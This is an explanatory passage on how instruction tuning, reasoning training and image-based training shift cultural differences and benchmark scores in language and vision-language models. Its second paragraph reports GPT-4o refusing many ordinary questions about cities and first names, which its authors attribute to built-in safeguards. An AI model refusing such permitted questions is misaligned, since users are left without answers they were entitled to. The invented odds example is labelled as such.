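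After a language model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further on requests paired with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers. This instruction tuning gives the model default habits, which can hide differences between cultures without erasing them. Suppose a model would begin 20 percent of its English captions and 40 percent of its Japanese captions with the background. Tuning on examples that mostly start with the main object might divide the odds of starting with the background by four in both languages. The odds would fall from 1 to 4 and 2 to 3 to 1 to 16 and 1 to 6, so the rates would be about 6 and 14 percent. The language shift drops from 20 points to 8, although the model distinguishes between the languages as well as before. A prompt or further tuning that reverses the change would bring the difference back. (These figures are invented.)

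GPT-4o refused to answer 64 percent of Veselovsky and colleagues' questions about cities and 32 percent of those about first names when the questions didn't name a country. They attribute the refusals to built-in safeguards. Wang and colleagues found a different default when they asked R1-Qwen-14B to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. It reasoned about empathy and said no, although the most common American answer is yes. After fine-tuning on reasoning that mentioned each country's norms, it said yes. Its original answer may reflect how developers want an assistant to sound more than what the model has learned about Americans.

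Further training can raise or lower a model's score without changing its size. On Wang and colleagues' survey test, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.96, and the version trained to reason scored 64.13. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 66.56, and the reasoning version scored 65.55. These differences of 1.17 and 1.01 points are nearly as large as the 1.42-point difference between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models.

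Training on pictures can matter much more. The vision-language models Pangea and Molmo-7B-D both build on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and an OpenAI image encoder. According to *Pangea* (2024), its developers tuned the model on 6 million examples in 39 languages, with pictures that a language model had selected partly for their cultural content. Molmo's developers relied mainly on detailed English descriptions. In Nyandwi and colleagues' comparison, Pangea scored 59.9 on ALM-Bench and Molmo 49.1, but Molmo was slightly ahead on CVQA, with 58.7 against 56.9. On captions in many languages, Pangea scored 29.7 and Molmo 6.0.
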